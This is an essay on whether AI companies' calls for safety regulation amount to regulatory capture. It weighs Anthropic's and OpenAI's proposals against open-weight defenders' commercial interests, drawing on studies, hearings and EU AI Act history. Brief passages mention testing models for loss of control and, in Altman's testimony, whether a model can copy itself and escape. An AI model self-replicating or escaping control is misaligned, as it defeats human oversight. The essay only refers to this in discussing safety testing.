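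Rejecting a claim because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. They are right that it is a mistake, but this applies more to arguments than to testimony. If a company argues that fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, anyone with an open model can test that, so the company's motives don't matter. If it reports that an unreleased model can break into banks, outsiders can't test the claim and should consider what the company gains by making it.

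Independent testing reduces this dependence. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the comparison with bank supervision, saying that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. That is a good objection if the evaluators are meant to restrain Anthropic, but it matters less if their job is to tell the public whether the company's warnings are accurate, provided they can publish their findings.

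Supporters of safety rules commit the genetic fallacy too. When Nvidia, Microsoft and many others signed an open letter for open weights in the summer of 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, called them "amoral profit-maximizing businesses" that wanted a product they depend on to be cheap. He may be right about why they signed, but Nvidia's interest in selling chips is no more a reason to reject the letter than Anthropic's interest in selling Claude is a reason to reject Anthropic's warnings. Mowshowitz also disputes the letter's safety claims directly.

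### Amodei's exchange with Baker and Sacks

Amodei made his own defence after a rumour spread in August 2026. Gavin Baker, managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the All-In podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called this "completely false". Baker thanked him for the correction, but said the larger issue was that serious people believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and by then a former White House AI adviser, repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

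Baker had presented a choice between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. Amodei replied on X on 15 August that this was a "false choice" and that Silicon Valley underrates how far fair institutions can spread power. He used the courts as an analogy, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

He then said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. He gave these examples:

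- SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic supported, and the vetoed SB 1047, on which it was ambivalent, "completely exempt" companies below a certain size. (This overstates SB 53, which puts some lighter duties on smaller frontier developers.)
- Anthropic had advocated stricter government tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.
- He had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's preferred version of it would slow the very best models but not those catching up. Willison (2026) quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

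Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because models improve as developers spend more on computation. He thought open weights helped a little but mostly shifted power to whoever had the most chips. He believed the right rules could limit the risks, constrain frontier companies and leave room for open-weight models. He had said in July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on them.

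His point about chips is only partly right, because publishing the weights gives real power to firms and universities that could not have afforded to train the model. Even if AI concentrates power anyway, a bad rule could concentrate it further. The comparison with courts depends on how the regulator works. A court publishes its reasons and hears appeals, whereas an agency with loosely defined powers might favour companies with friends in government.

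Baker had also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei answered that people distrust companies and governments in general, and that an advertising campaign would not help. He thought honesty about the risks was right and at least no worse for public trust. He said the most accurate criticism of the industry was that it had not yet delivered on its big promises.

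### Restaurants, cars and nuclear material

Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He said models would wait in long queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, a Fortune newsletter, took Amodei's side. He repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kahn noted that California's new law had made this less true. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them.

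Kahn concedes that big chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily and have more lobbying power. He thinks the public is better off with them anyway, and says the same of vehicle inspections and driving licences. On China, he points out that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

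These comparisons answer the claim that safety regulation always destroys competition, but they are less helpful on open weights. A restaurant is cheap to open and serves a local market, so thousands can survive under rules that might put a small model developer out of business. An inspector can also close a restaurant that makes people ill, whereas nobody can withdraw a published model. Nuclear material is closer to what safety advocates fear, but governments prohibit people from giving it away.

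Aviation may be the most useful comparison. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, models its proposals on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft as safe. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of a regulator that kept out new airlines, was a separate body. Congress deregulated airline routes in 1978 but kept safety certification. So a government can regulate safety without controlling who competes, although certification costs remain a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to build airliners.

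### Rules that bind the companies proposing them

The June essay proposes mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic would be among the first companies affected.

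Critics reply that Anthropic would also be among the companies best able to cope with the rules. Forkast, a news site, argues that testing is manageable for a company worth about $965 billion but a barrier for smaller laboratories and open-source contributors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug gets through. It rightly makes this argument "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". A rule that applied only above a compute threshold would exempt most of the small developers Forkast mentions, unless they modify large models and the rule covers modified versions.

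The threshold doesn't help a large developer that publishes weights. Meta or Alibaba could cross it and face the same tests as Anthropic, but the consequences would differ. Amodei says regulators should block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. They can't reverse an open release, so they would probably demand more evidence from open developers before release. Amodei also wants companies with advanced models to protect their weights against theft, and Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have frontier developers secure their whole development environment. Protecting weights from theft makes no sense once they are published, so a law would need an exception for open release, or the duty could become a ban on it.

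It is also unclear whether the strictest rules should cover only the leading models or every model above a fixed level of ability. Amodei's claim to be helping challengers is strongest if the rules cover only the leaders. But a model that can help build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, and under such rules an open developer can release a model with the same ability a year later. A fixed threshold fits the safety argument better, but it is harder on competition because it will eventually cover smaller and open developers as training gets cheaper.

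Amodei's later proposals include both kinds. In November 2026 he set out five principles for companies at or near the frontier, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). One would make developers wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, which would mostly affect leading companies. Another would let authorities stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. This rule could affect a company that is still catching up.

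### Bills that exempt open models

Mowshowitz complains that opponents call almost any safety bill an attack on open source, even if it puts no duty on open models. His example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The first analysis he saw accepted that the bill wouldn't end open source, but still condemned it because a regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may always publish any open model. He admits he hadn't yet read the whole bill.

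He makes a similar point about the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers. Nobody can do this with published weights, but the bill covers only hosted models, so he considers open developers exempt. He expects them to fear that Congress will change the definition later, but answers that a government determined to ban open models already has other ways to do it.

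Mowshowitz is right that a bill which burdens only closed developers doesn't restrict open ones. But an official who can lower a threshold can bring in new developers without another vote in Congress. Mowshowitz also says that open models at the frontier are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, and open developers can reasonably suspect that people who believe that will want the exemption to end. Congress could address much of this concern by setting the threshold in the law, though the law might then become outdated quickly.

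### Would a company after profit ask for no rules?

Fortune reported that Bill Gurley answered this in 2023 by quoting Stigler on how industries acquire regulation. Salop and Scheffman showed that a company can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs, so a company's request for regulation is not, on its own, evidence of public spirit.

A better version of the argument rests on sacrifices Anthropic made that did not also burden its competitors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a list that Amodei gave to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. It includes aggressive filtering of biology questions, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and support for chip export controls. The filtering is fairly good evidence because it annoys Anthropic's customers and doesn't burden anyone else. Support for export controls is much weaker evidence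 because the controls also hold back the Chinese developers whose open models compete with Claude.

Calvin's own list included $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list cost the company a good deal, but thinks circumstances forced several of them. In November Anthropic added to Amodei's list by postponing the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic keeps its lead if all the leading developers slow down together, but delaying alone lets the others catch up.

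In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, proposes a more expensive test. He believes Amodei is sincere and asks him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow AI development, and it might, since developers would earn less from each expensive model. But a refusal wouldn't show that Amodei was protecting his profits, because someone who sincerely thinks dangerous weights should stay private would also refuse.

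Even Sacks has conceded that Anthropic's motives may be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. He still objected that the company wanted developers to seek federal permission before releasing models. Evidence that Amodei is sincere can't rebut that objection, because it is about the rule rather than his motives.

### A sound worry and a badly drawn rule

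The defence has to concede that people can be right about a danger and still propose bad rules for it. Amodei writes in the June essay that laws passed in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of creating pointless compliance work while missing the most important dangers, which he says is why Anthropic supported transparency laws first. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says that several early proposals set their compute thresholds too low and that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake.

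Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in September 2026, drew similar criticism from people who share the company's fears. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* mainly criticises the bill because it would override state laws without putting a strong enough federal standard in their place. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording. Calvin also thought the draft made it far too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Cimino said the aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block such a model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. A court hearing could protect a small open developer from an arbitrary official, but it would also give Anthropic's lawyers a chance to delay action against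 the company.

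## The view that the industry captures policy by weakening rules

Critics of Anthropic's draft federal bill feared that it would regulate AI companies too lightly, whereas Andreessen, Ng and Sacks fear laws that would overburden the leading companies' competitors. Some researchers accept that AI companies try to capture policy but think the more likely result is weak regulation or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. These researchers think both open and closed developers lobby for that result.

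Lobbying to weaken rules doesn't rule out capture through barriers to entry. A company can ask for a licensing scheme that would keep out newcomers while lobbying to reduce the requirements on licence holders.

### What seventeen interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's because it doesn't mention intent.

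The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

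Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or no rules. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and laws that put duties on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said developers' products were not yet commercially successful, so they had no market position to protect. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

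The first reason is out of date, since the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. The second is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork, but not to complaints about a limit on release, which would affect a rich open-weight developer as much as a poor one. A former congressional staffer described how the two kinds of capture can combine. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up.

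Wei and colleagues counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence as important:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by warning of an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials directly, in meetings, at dinners and through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, supply computing power and promote scholars who already agree with them |
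| Information management | 9 | Withhold unfavourable facts and publicise flattering examples |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor articles and events, and cultivate journalists |

Four experts thought donations and gifts were already important. Only one mentioned deliberately delaying official work, and only one mentioned flooding officials with more information than they could process.

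The examples involve both open and closed developers. One expert described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold for the most advanced ones. Two separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the open-weight developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Another said that many elected officials took a16z's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. An expert also complained that OpenAI, a closed developer, had published much less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private, as OpenAI was when it lobbied to soften the EU AI Act.

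Most of the experts did not think American policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues warn against saying so while the rules are still under debate, and they question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that serve the accuser's interests, citing a16z and LeCun among their examples.

The sample was small and not random, although the researchers sought people with varied politics. They asked only about harmful influence, mainly in the United States, at a time when no rules on general-purpose AI were being enforced there or in Europe. The counts show which channels the experts noticed, and these may not be the most effective ones. People at advocacy groups may be more inclined than start-up founders to worry about weak rules, and the researchers interviewed no one as a founder.

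### Capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news reports. Their "Big AI" includes closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that have published weights, such as Meta and DeepSeek, and the chip maker Nvidia. They sorted the methods of capture into 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
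- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee;
- market influence, such as recruiting small firms to oppose a rule;
- elusion of law, which includes breaking the law, stretching its meaning and moving work to countries with weaker rules;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks.

They applied this scheme to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool of stories they had collected for being about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35.

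The final count was 249 instances of capture mechanisms. All 25 articles in the first pool contained at least one, as one would expect, and so did 64 of the 75 Reuters reports. The choice of articles greatly affected the results, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the first pool and 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Influence over debate was the most common category, followed by elusion of law, which mostly consisted of alleged violations or strained readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

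The justifications that companies and officials gave are more relevant to whether capture weakens rules. Birhane and colleagues found justifications in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 themes. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. None of the themes was that AI is so dangerous that governments should license it, even though one of the periods studied included the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, when talk of extinction was at its height.

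But the scheme was badly suited to finding entry-barrier capture. It has a label for playing down risks but none for exaggerating them, and the nearest is a label for hyping what the technology can do. The labellers also did not record whether a company published its weights or whether a rule became weaker. A company's breach of copyright law counts as an instance of a capture mechanism even if no regulator changed anything, so the 249 instances are not all cases of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation. Their study is decent evidence of what companies say when they want lighter rules, but it can't show that companies seldom seek stricter ones.

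### Safety techniques as a case against oversight

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that programmers can write code to reduce the law's burden on them. The developers of file-sharing networks, for example, designed them to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding existing law from shaping future law, which he thought companies did mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technology to do both.

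Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. If a messaging company cannot read its users' messages, it doesn't have to search them when a court or regulator asks. This gives users real privacy and also saves the company money.

Their examples of ways to change future law are open-source releases, evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of training a model to behave as intended). They think companies use open releases to seek exemptions, exploiting the vagueness of "open". Evaluations can support voluntary promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. These promises make self-regulation look adequate and the companies look like the natural authorities on testing. Alignment techniques can make it harder to say who is liable for harm.

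Companies can also argue for waiting on the grounds that safety science is immature. In 2024 Amodei wrote in response to California's SB 1047 that the science of evaluating models was so new that legislators shouldn't be too prescriptive yet. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should concentrate on developing this science.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. Their paper describes how companies could use them but does not measure how often this has changed a law. Amodei's argument may have been correct, since a law that requires an unreliable test could do more harm than good. One way to tell caution from delay is to check whether the company says what evidence would justify a stricter law and accepts lighter duties in the meantime. Anthropic's later support for SB 53, the California transparency law, counts in its favour here.

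### The evidence companies give regulators

Companies might also weaken rules by supplying most of the technical information that officials rely on. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called one version of this "information capture", in which well-resourced companies submit so much complex material that others can't keep up. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in public comments to American federal agencies, which often have to invite and consider comments before issuing a rule.

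The study covered 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, excluding very short comments and those from mass campaigns. It used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter while adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to them.

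Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between how often businesses and others cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight organisations, or 5 per cent of those they examined, made 55 per cent of the self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

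These results are evidence against information capture through public comments. They are consistent with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information. But companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as private meetings and testimony to Congress, and a company with good access may not bother to write a well-sourced comment. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any citation affected a regulator, and they did not separate open from closed developers.

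The researchers go further than their data allow when they call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen officials' choices, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. They did not record which policies the comments favoured, and a group can cite fifty articles that all support the same policy.

### What defenders of open weights sell

The companies that defend open weights have commercial reasons too. Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Suppose a business would pay up to $5 to have a model process a batch of documents, and the computing costs $3. The business won't buy the computing if the developer charges $6 for the model, but it will if the model is free. Sellers of complements to models therefore gain when models become cheap.

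Nvidia sells chips, which both open and closed models need to run. It is better off with thousands of customers running open models themselves than with a few closed developers and cloud companies buying in bulk, because large buyers can bargain hard over price or design their own chips, as Google and Amazon have done.

Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and can host an open model without paying its developer for each query. But their interests are mixed, because Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic. Microsoft signed the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights, defending products that compete with OpenAI's.

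Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Cheap models help it build features that keep people on its apps, and if outside programmers improve its published models, it can use their work. Free models also make it harder for OpenAI or Google to charge Meta a high price or control what it builds. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. If selling access became an important part of its business, Meta would have less reason to publish its best weights.

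Venture capital firms such as a16z own shares in start-ups that build products on other people's models. Free models reduce those start-ups' costs, which makes the shares more valuable. Because a16z has also invested in Mistral, which releases open models, it gains directly from lighter rules on open developers.

Open developers can profit from regulation that exempts them. A law that imposes costs only on closed models raises closed developers' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described, but here the beneficiaries are open developers and the companies that sell them chips and computing. A safety advocate or a small laboratory may have good reasons to support the exemption, but it still gives open developers a commercial advantage, just as a rule that burdens only open models gives one to closed developers.

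The two camps also share some goals. Birhane and colleagues note that a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both backed a political committee set up to promote policies friendly to the AI industry. The camps disagree about how far to protect open models, but both gain if the law places few requirements on developers in general.

### Does interest count equally against both camps?

An official who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of the company's commercial interests should also discount Nvidia's assurances that open models are safe.

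But even if both companies are equally selfish, the effects on the public can differ. The best reply from defenders of open weights is that competition spreads its gains widely, whereas a company that excludes competitors profits largely at its customers' expense.

Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a job that costs $4 to run, and 1,000 customers buy it. Then someone releases an equally good open model. Hosting companies compete until the price falls to $4, and another 600 customers start buying. The original customers save a total of $6,000, which the closed developer loses. If the values the new customers place on the job are spread evenly between $4 and $10, they gain an average of $3 each, or $1,800 in total. Customers therefore gain $7,800, and society gains $1,800 after subtracting the developer's loss. A ban on the open model would reverse these gains and losses. Nvidia also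 gains from the release, but mainly because more people are using AI, so its interest aligns with the customers'.

This is a good argument against treating the two interests as equivalent, and it doesn't depend on Nvidia or Meta being generous, but it has gaps. The lost $6,000 might have helped pay for the next model, so customers could lose something later. Nvidia has few strong competitors, so it could also raise its prices and keep part of the customers' savings. Most importantly, the calculation covers only buyers and sellers, so it leaves out the harm to victims if the release helps someone commit a serious crime. If that expected harm, valued in dollars, is more than $1,800, the release does more harm than good, however widely competition spreads the savings.

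The argument also applies only to rules that would keep open models off the market. A disclosure law that a small laboratory can easily meet excludes almost nobody, so opposing it does little for competition. The argument applies even less to requests for protection from lawsuits. If a venture firm persuades legislators to shield its start-ups from liability, the start-ups may charge less, but people harmed by the products lose their compensation.

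## What developers asked of Washington and Brussels, 2019 to 2025

The argument from competition applies to rules that would keep open models off the market, so it matters which rules closed developers requested. Their testimony, written comments and policy papers provide a fairly good public record. The record is incomplete because companies can ask for something else in private, but a company that wanted a law against open weights would at some point have to describe it to somebody.

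### GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a language model's weights on safety grounds in February 2019, before it had a model to sell. The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam.

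OpenAI asked almost nothing of governments. It suggested that they monitor the spread and effects of AI, and it raised the idea of penalties for misuse in a footnote. It called its decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

The company then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study risks and benefits. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so OpenAI reasoned that publishing the full model would add little danger. Another team showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and in November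 2019 it published the full weights.

The GPT-2 episode supports the defenders' point that the safety concerns predate the commercial interests. OpenAI had no product that a free GPT-2 would have undercut, it did not ask for rules against anyone else, and it eventually released the model. Three signatories of the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. But the feared wave of fake text did not arrive in the nine months before the full release, which gave critics an early example of an overstated warning.

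In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, its next model, through a programming interface and kept the weights. It said at the time that selling access would pay for research and that controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse, and it repeated both reasons in a later filing (OpenAI 2024). Both are plausible. From then on, OpenAI had safety and commercial reasons for the same release policy, so it was harder to tell from the policy which mattered more.

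### The "no moat" memo

Some critics consider a memo leaked from Google in May 2023 direct evidence of the commercial motive. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in investors' slang, is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fortune reported that Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, wrote the memo and that it had appeared inside the company in early April.

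Sernau was reacting to the work of hobbyists, who improved Meta's LLaMA model within weeks of its weights leaking in March. They mostly used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction, stored as the product of two thin tables of numbers. In a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them, about 16.8 million numbers. A correction made from two tables of 4,096 by 8 has only 65,536. Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100 for the most popular model sizes.

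He concluded that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He wrote that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality.

The memo is decent evidence that someone inside a closed developer saw open models as a commercial threat, but much weaker evidence of lobbying. Sernau was one employee, and Patel and Ahmad wrote that they disagreed with him, as did other researchers they had asked. Some of his evidence was thin, and he called the method behind one claim of parity with Google's chatbot "suspect". He did not propose approaching government. He advised Google to work with the open-source community and publish the weights of some small models, and Google began releasing small open-weight models, called Gemma, in February 2024. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the memo shows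 a motive, but he recommended the opposite of shutting rivals out.

### Altman asks for a licence

Twelve days after the leak, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, gives a rush transcript of the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do if he were in charge, Altman named three measures:

1. a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence;
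2. safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild;
3. audits by independent experts.

Licensing is among the stricter release rules, so this was a large request, but Altman narrowed it in later answers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence only for systems much more powerful than those of the time. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but that he would prefer to define dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a different framework for less capable models because "we don't wanna stop our open source community".

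When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman again said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups or open-source projects. But he added, "We still need them to comply with things."

Altman exempted open models because he expected them to be small or less capable. Critics often leave out this exemption, while defenders tend to read too much into it, since he did not say that a frontier model should be exempt if its developer published the weights. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and suggested that licensees might have to adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards". Meta could hardly meet that condition for weights it had given away. The proposal would therefore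 have spared most open developers in 2023 but probably stopped any that caught up with the frontier.

When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman said that only a small number of companies would make frontier models, and that this had dangers but also benefits, since there would be fewer companies to watch. A critic could reasonably object that an incumbent was presenting its own market position as good for safety. But arms control officials also find a few holders of a technology easier to monitor than many. After the hearing, according to DP Tribune, Altman wrote that "regulatory capture is bad" and that models below the threshold should be left alone.

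The hearing also showed that large companies disagreed with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM, which could easily have afforded a licence, opposed a new agency and wanted rules on particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported an agency but warned that heavy burdens could "keep out the little players". Google told the government in June 2023 that it preferred to give the job to existing regulators, co-ordinated by a central technical body. Nine days after Altman's testimony, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a blueprint proposing licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Published weights can run in any data centre, so a strict version of the data-centre rule would have been harder on open developers than anything Altman proposed to the senators.

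Congress passed no licensing law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed a reporting requirement, which was milder than licensing. Developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the safety tests and the protection of the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The paper with company co-authors

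Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested more plainly that open release should sometimes wait, in a July white paper that Jeremy Howard responded to in his essay on "dislightenment". *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that governments would need a process for setting safety standards, information about what developers were building, and some way to make them comply. The last might include a regulator with power to impose penalties, or licences to deploy and perhaps even to develop frontier models.

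Anderljung and colleagues say dangerous abilities can spread through open-sourcing, reproduction by competitors, or theft. They say open release is often "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models, but they think frontier models may need stricter handling. They compare this to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw keep it secret until the company has released a patch. They suggest it may be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

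The comparison supports a delay better than it supports the condition they attach. A security embargo usually ends within months, because someone can write the patch. Nobody knows how to patch a published model, or how to show that releasing a very capable one is safe, so a temporary limit of this kind might never end. Like Özcan and colleagues' proposal, the condition puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants to publish. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law.

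The paper matters to the capture dispute partly because of who wrote it. Three of the six lead authors worked for closed developers: Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI. The other three came from research centres and universities, and the 18 further contributors included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply that an author agrees with every claim or that their employer endorses the paper.

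The paper should not be read as a filing by OpenAI or Google. At about the same time, Google was telling the government that it did not want a new AI regulator. But the disclaimer does not remove the concern about influence, because company staff helped set the terms in which officials discussed frontier models, the kind of agenda-setting that worried Wei and colleagues' interviewees. The paper is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It says licensing is likely to be warranted only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate, and that models then in use did not appear to have such dangerous capabilities.

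### The European exemption

In Brussels, closed developers mostly asked for less regulation. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. Legislators then considered whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk by default, since they might be used dangerously. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper opposing this, which Time published in June 2023. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, adding that customers could use it in high-risk ways. Time reported that Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to place the strictest duties on companies that applied a model to a risky task instead of on those that built it.

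This request would have helped open and closed developers alike and harmed the businesses that used their models. It may be an example of corrosive capture, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI wanted heavy rules everywhere. In May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a licence for future frontier models is a different rule from paperwork on existing ones, but OpenAI was clearly much more willing to accept the rule that nobody had yet drafted.

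The Act moved in the direction OpenAI wanted. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave them a separate set of duties. That autumn the opposition came mainly from governments with open-weight developers to protect. France had Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, which argued that Europe should regulate products and not the underlying models, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Groups with less money at stake, including Hugging Face, Creative Commons and the non-profit EleutherAI, had also asked for lighter duties on open-source development earlier that year, in the summer.

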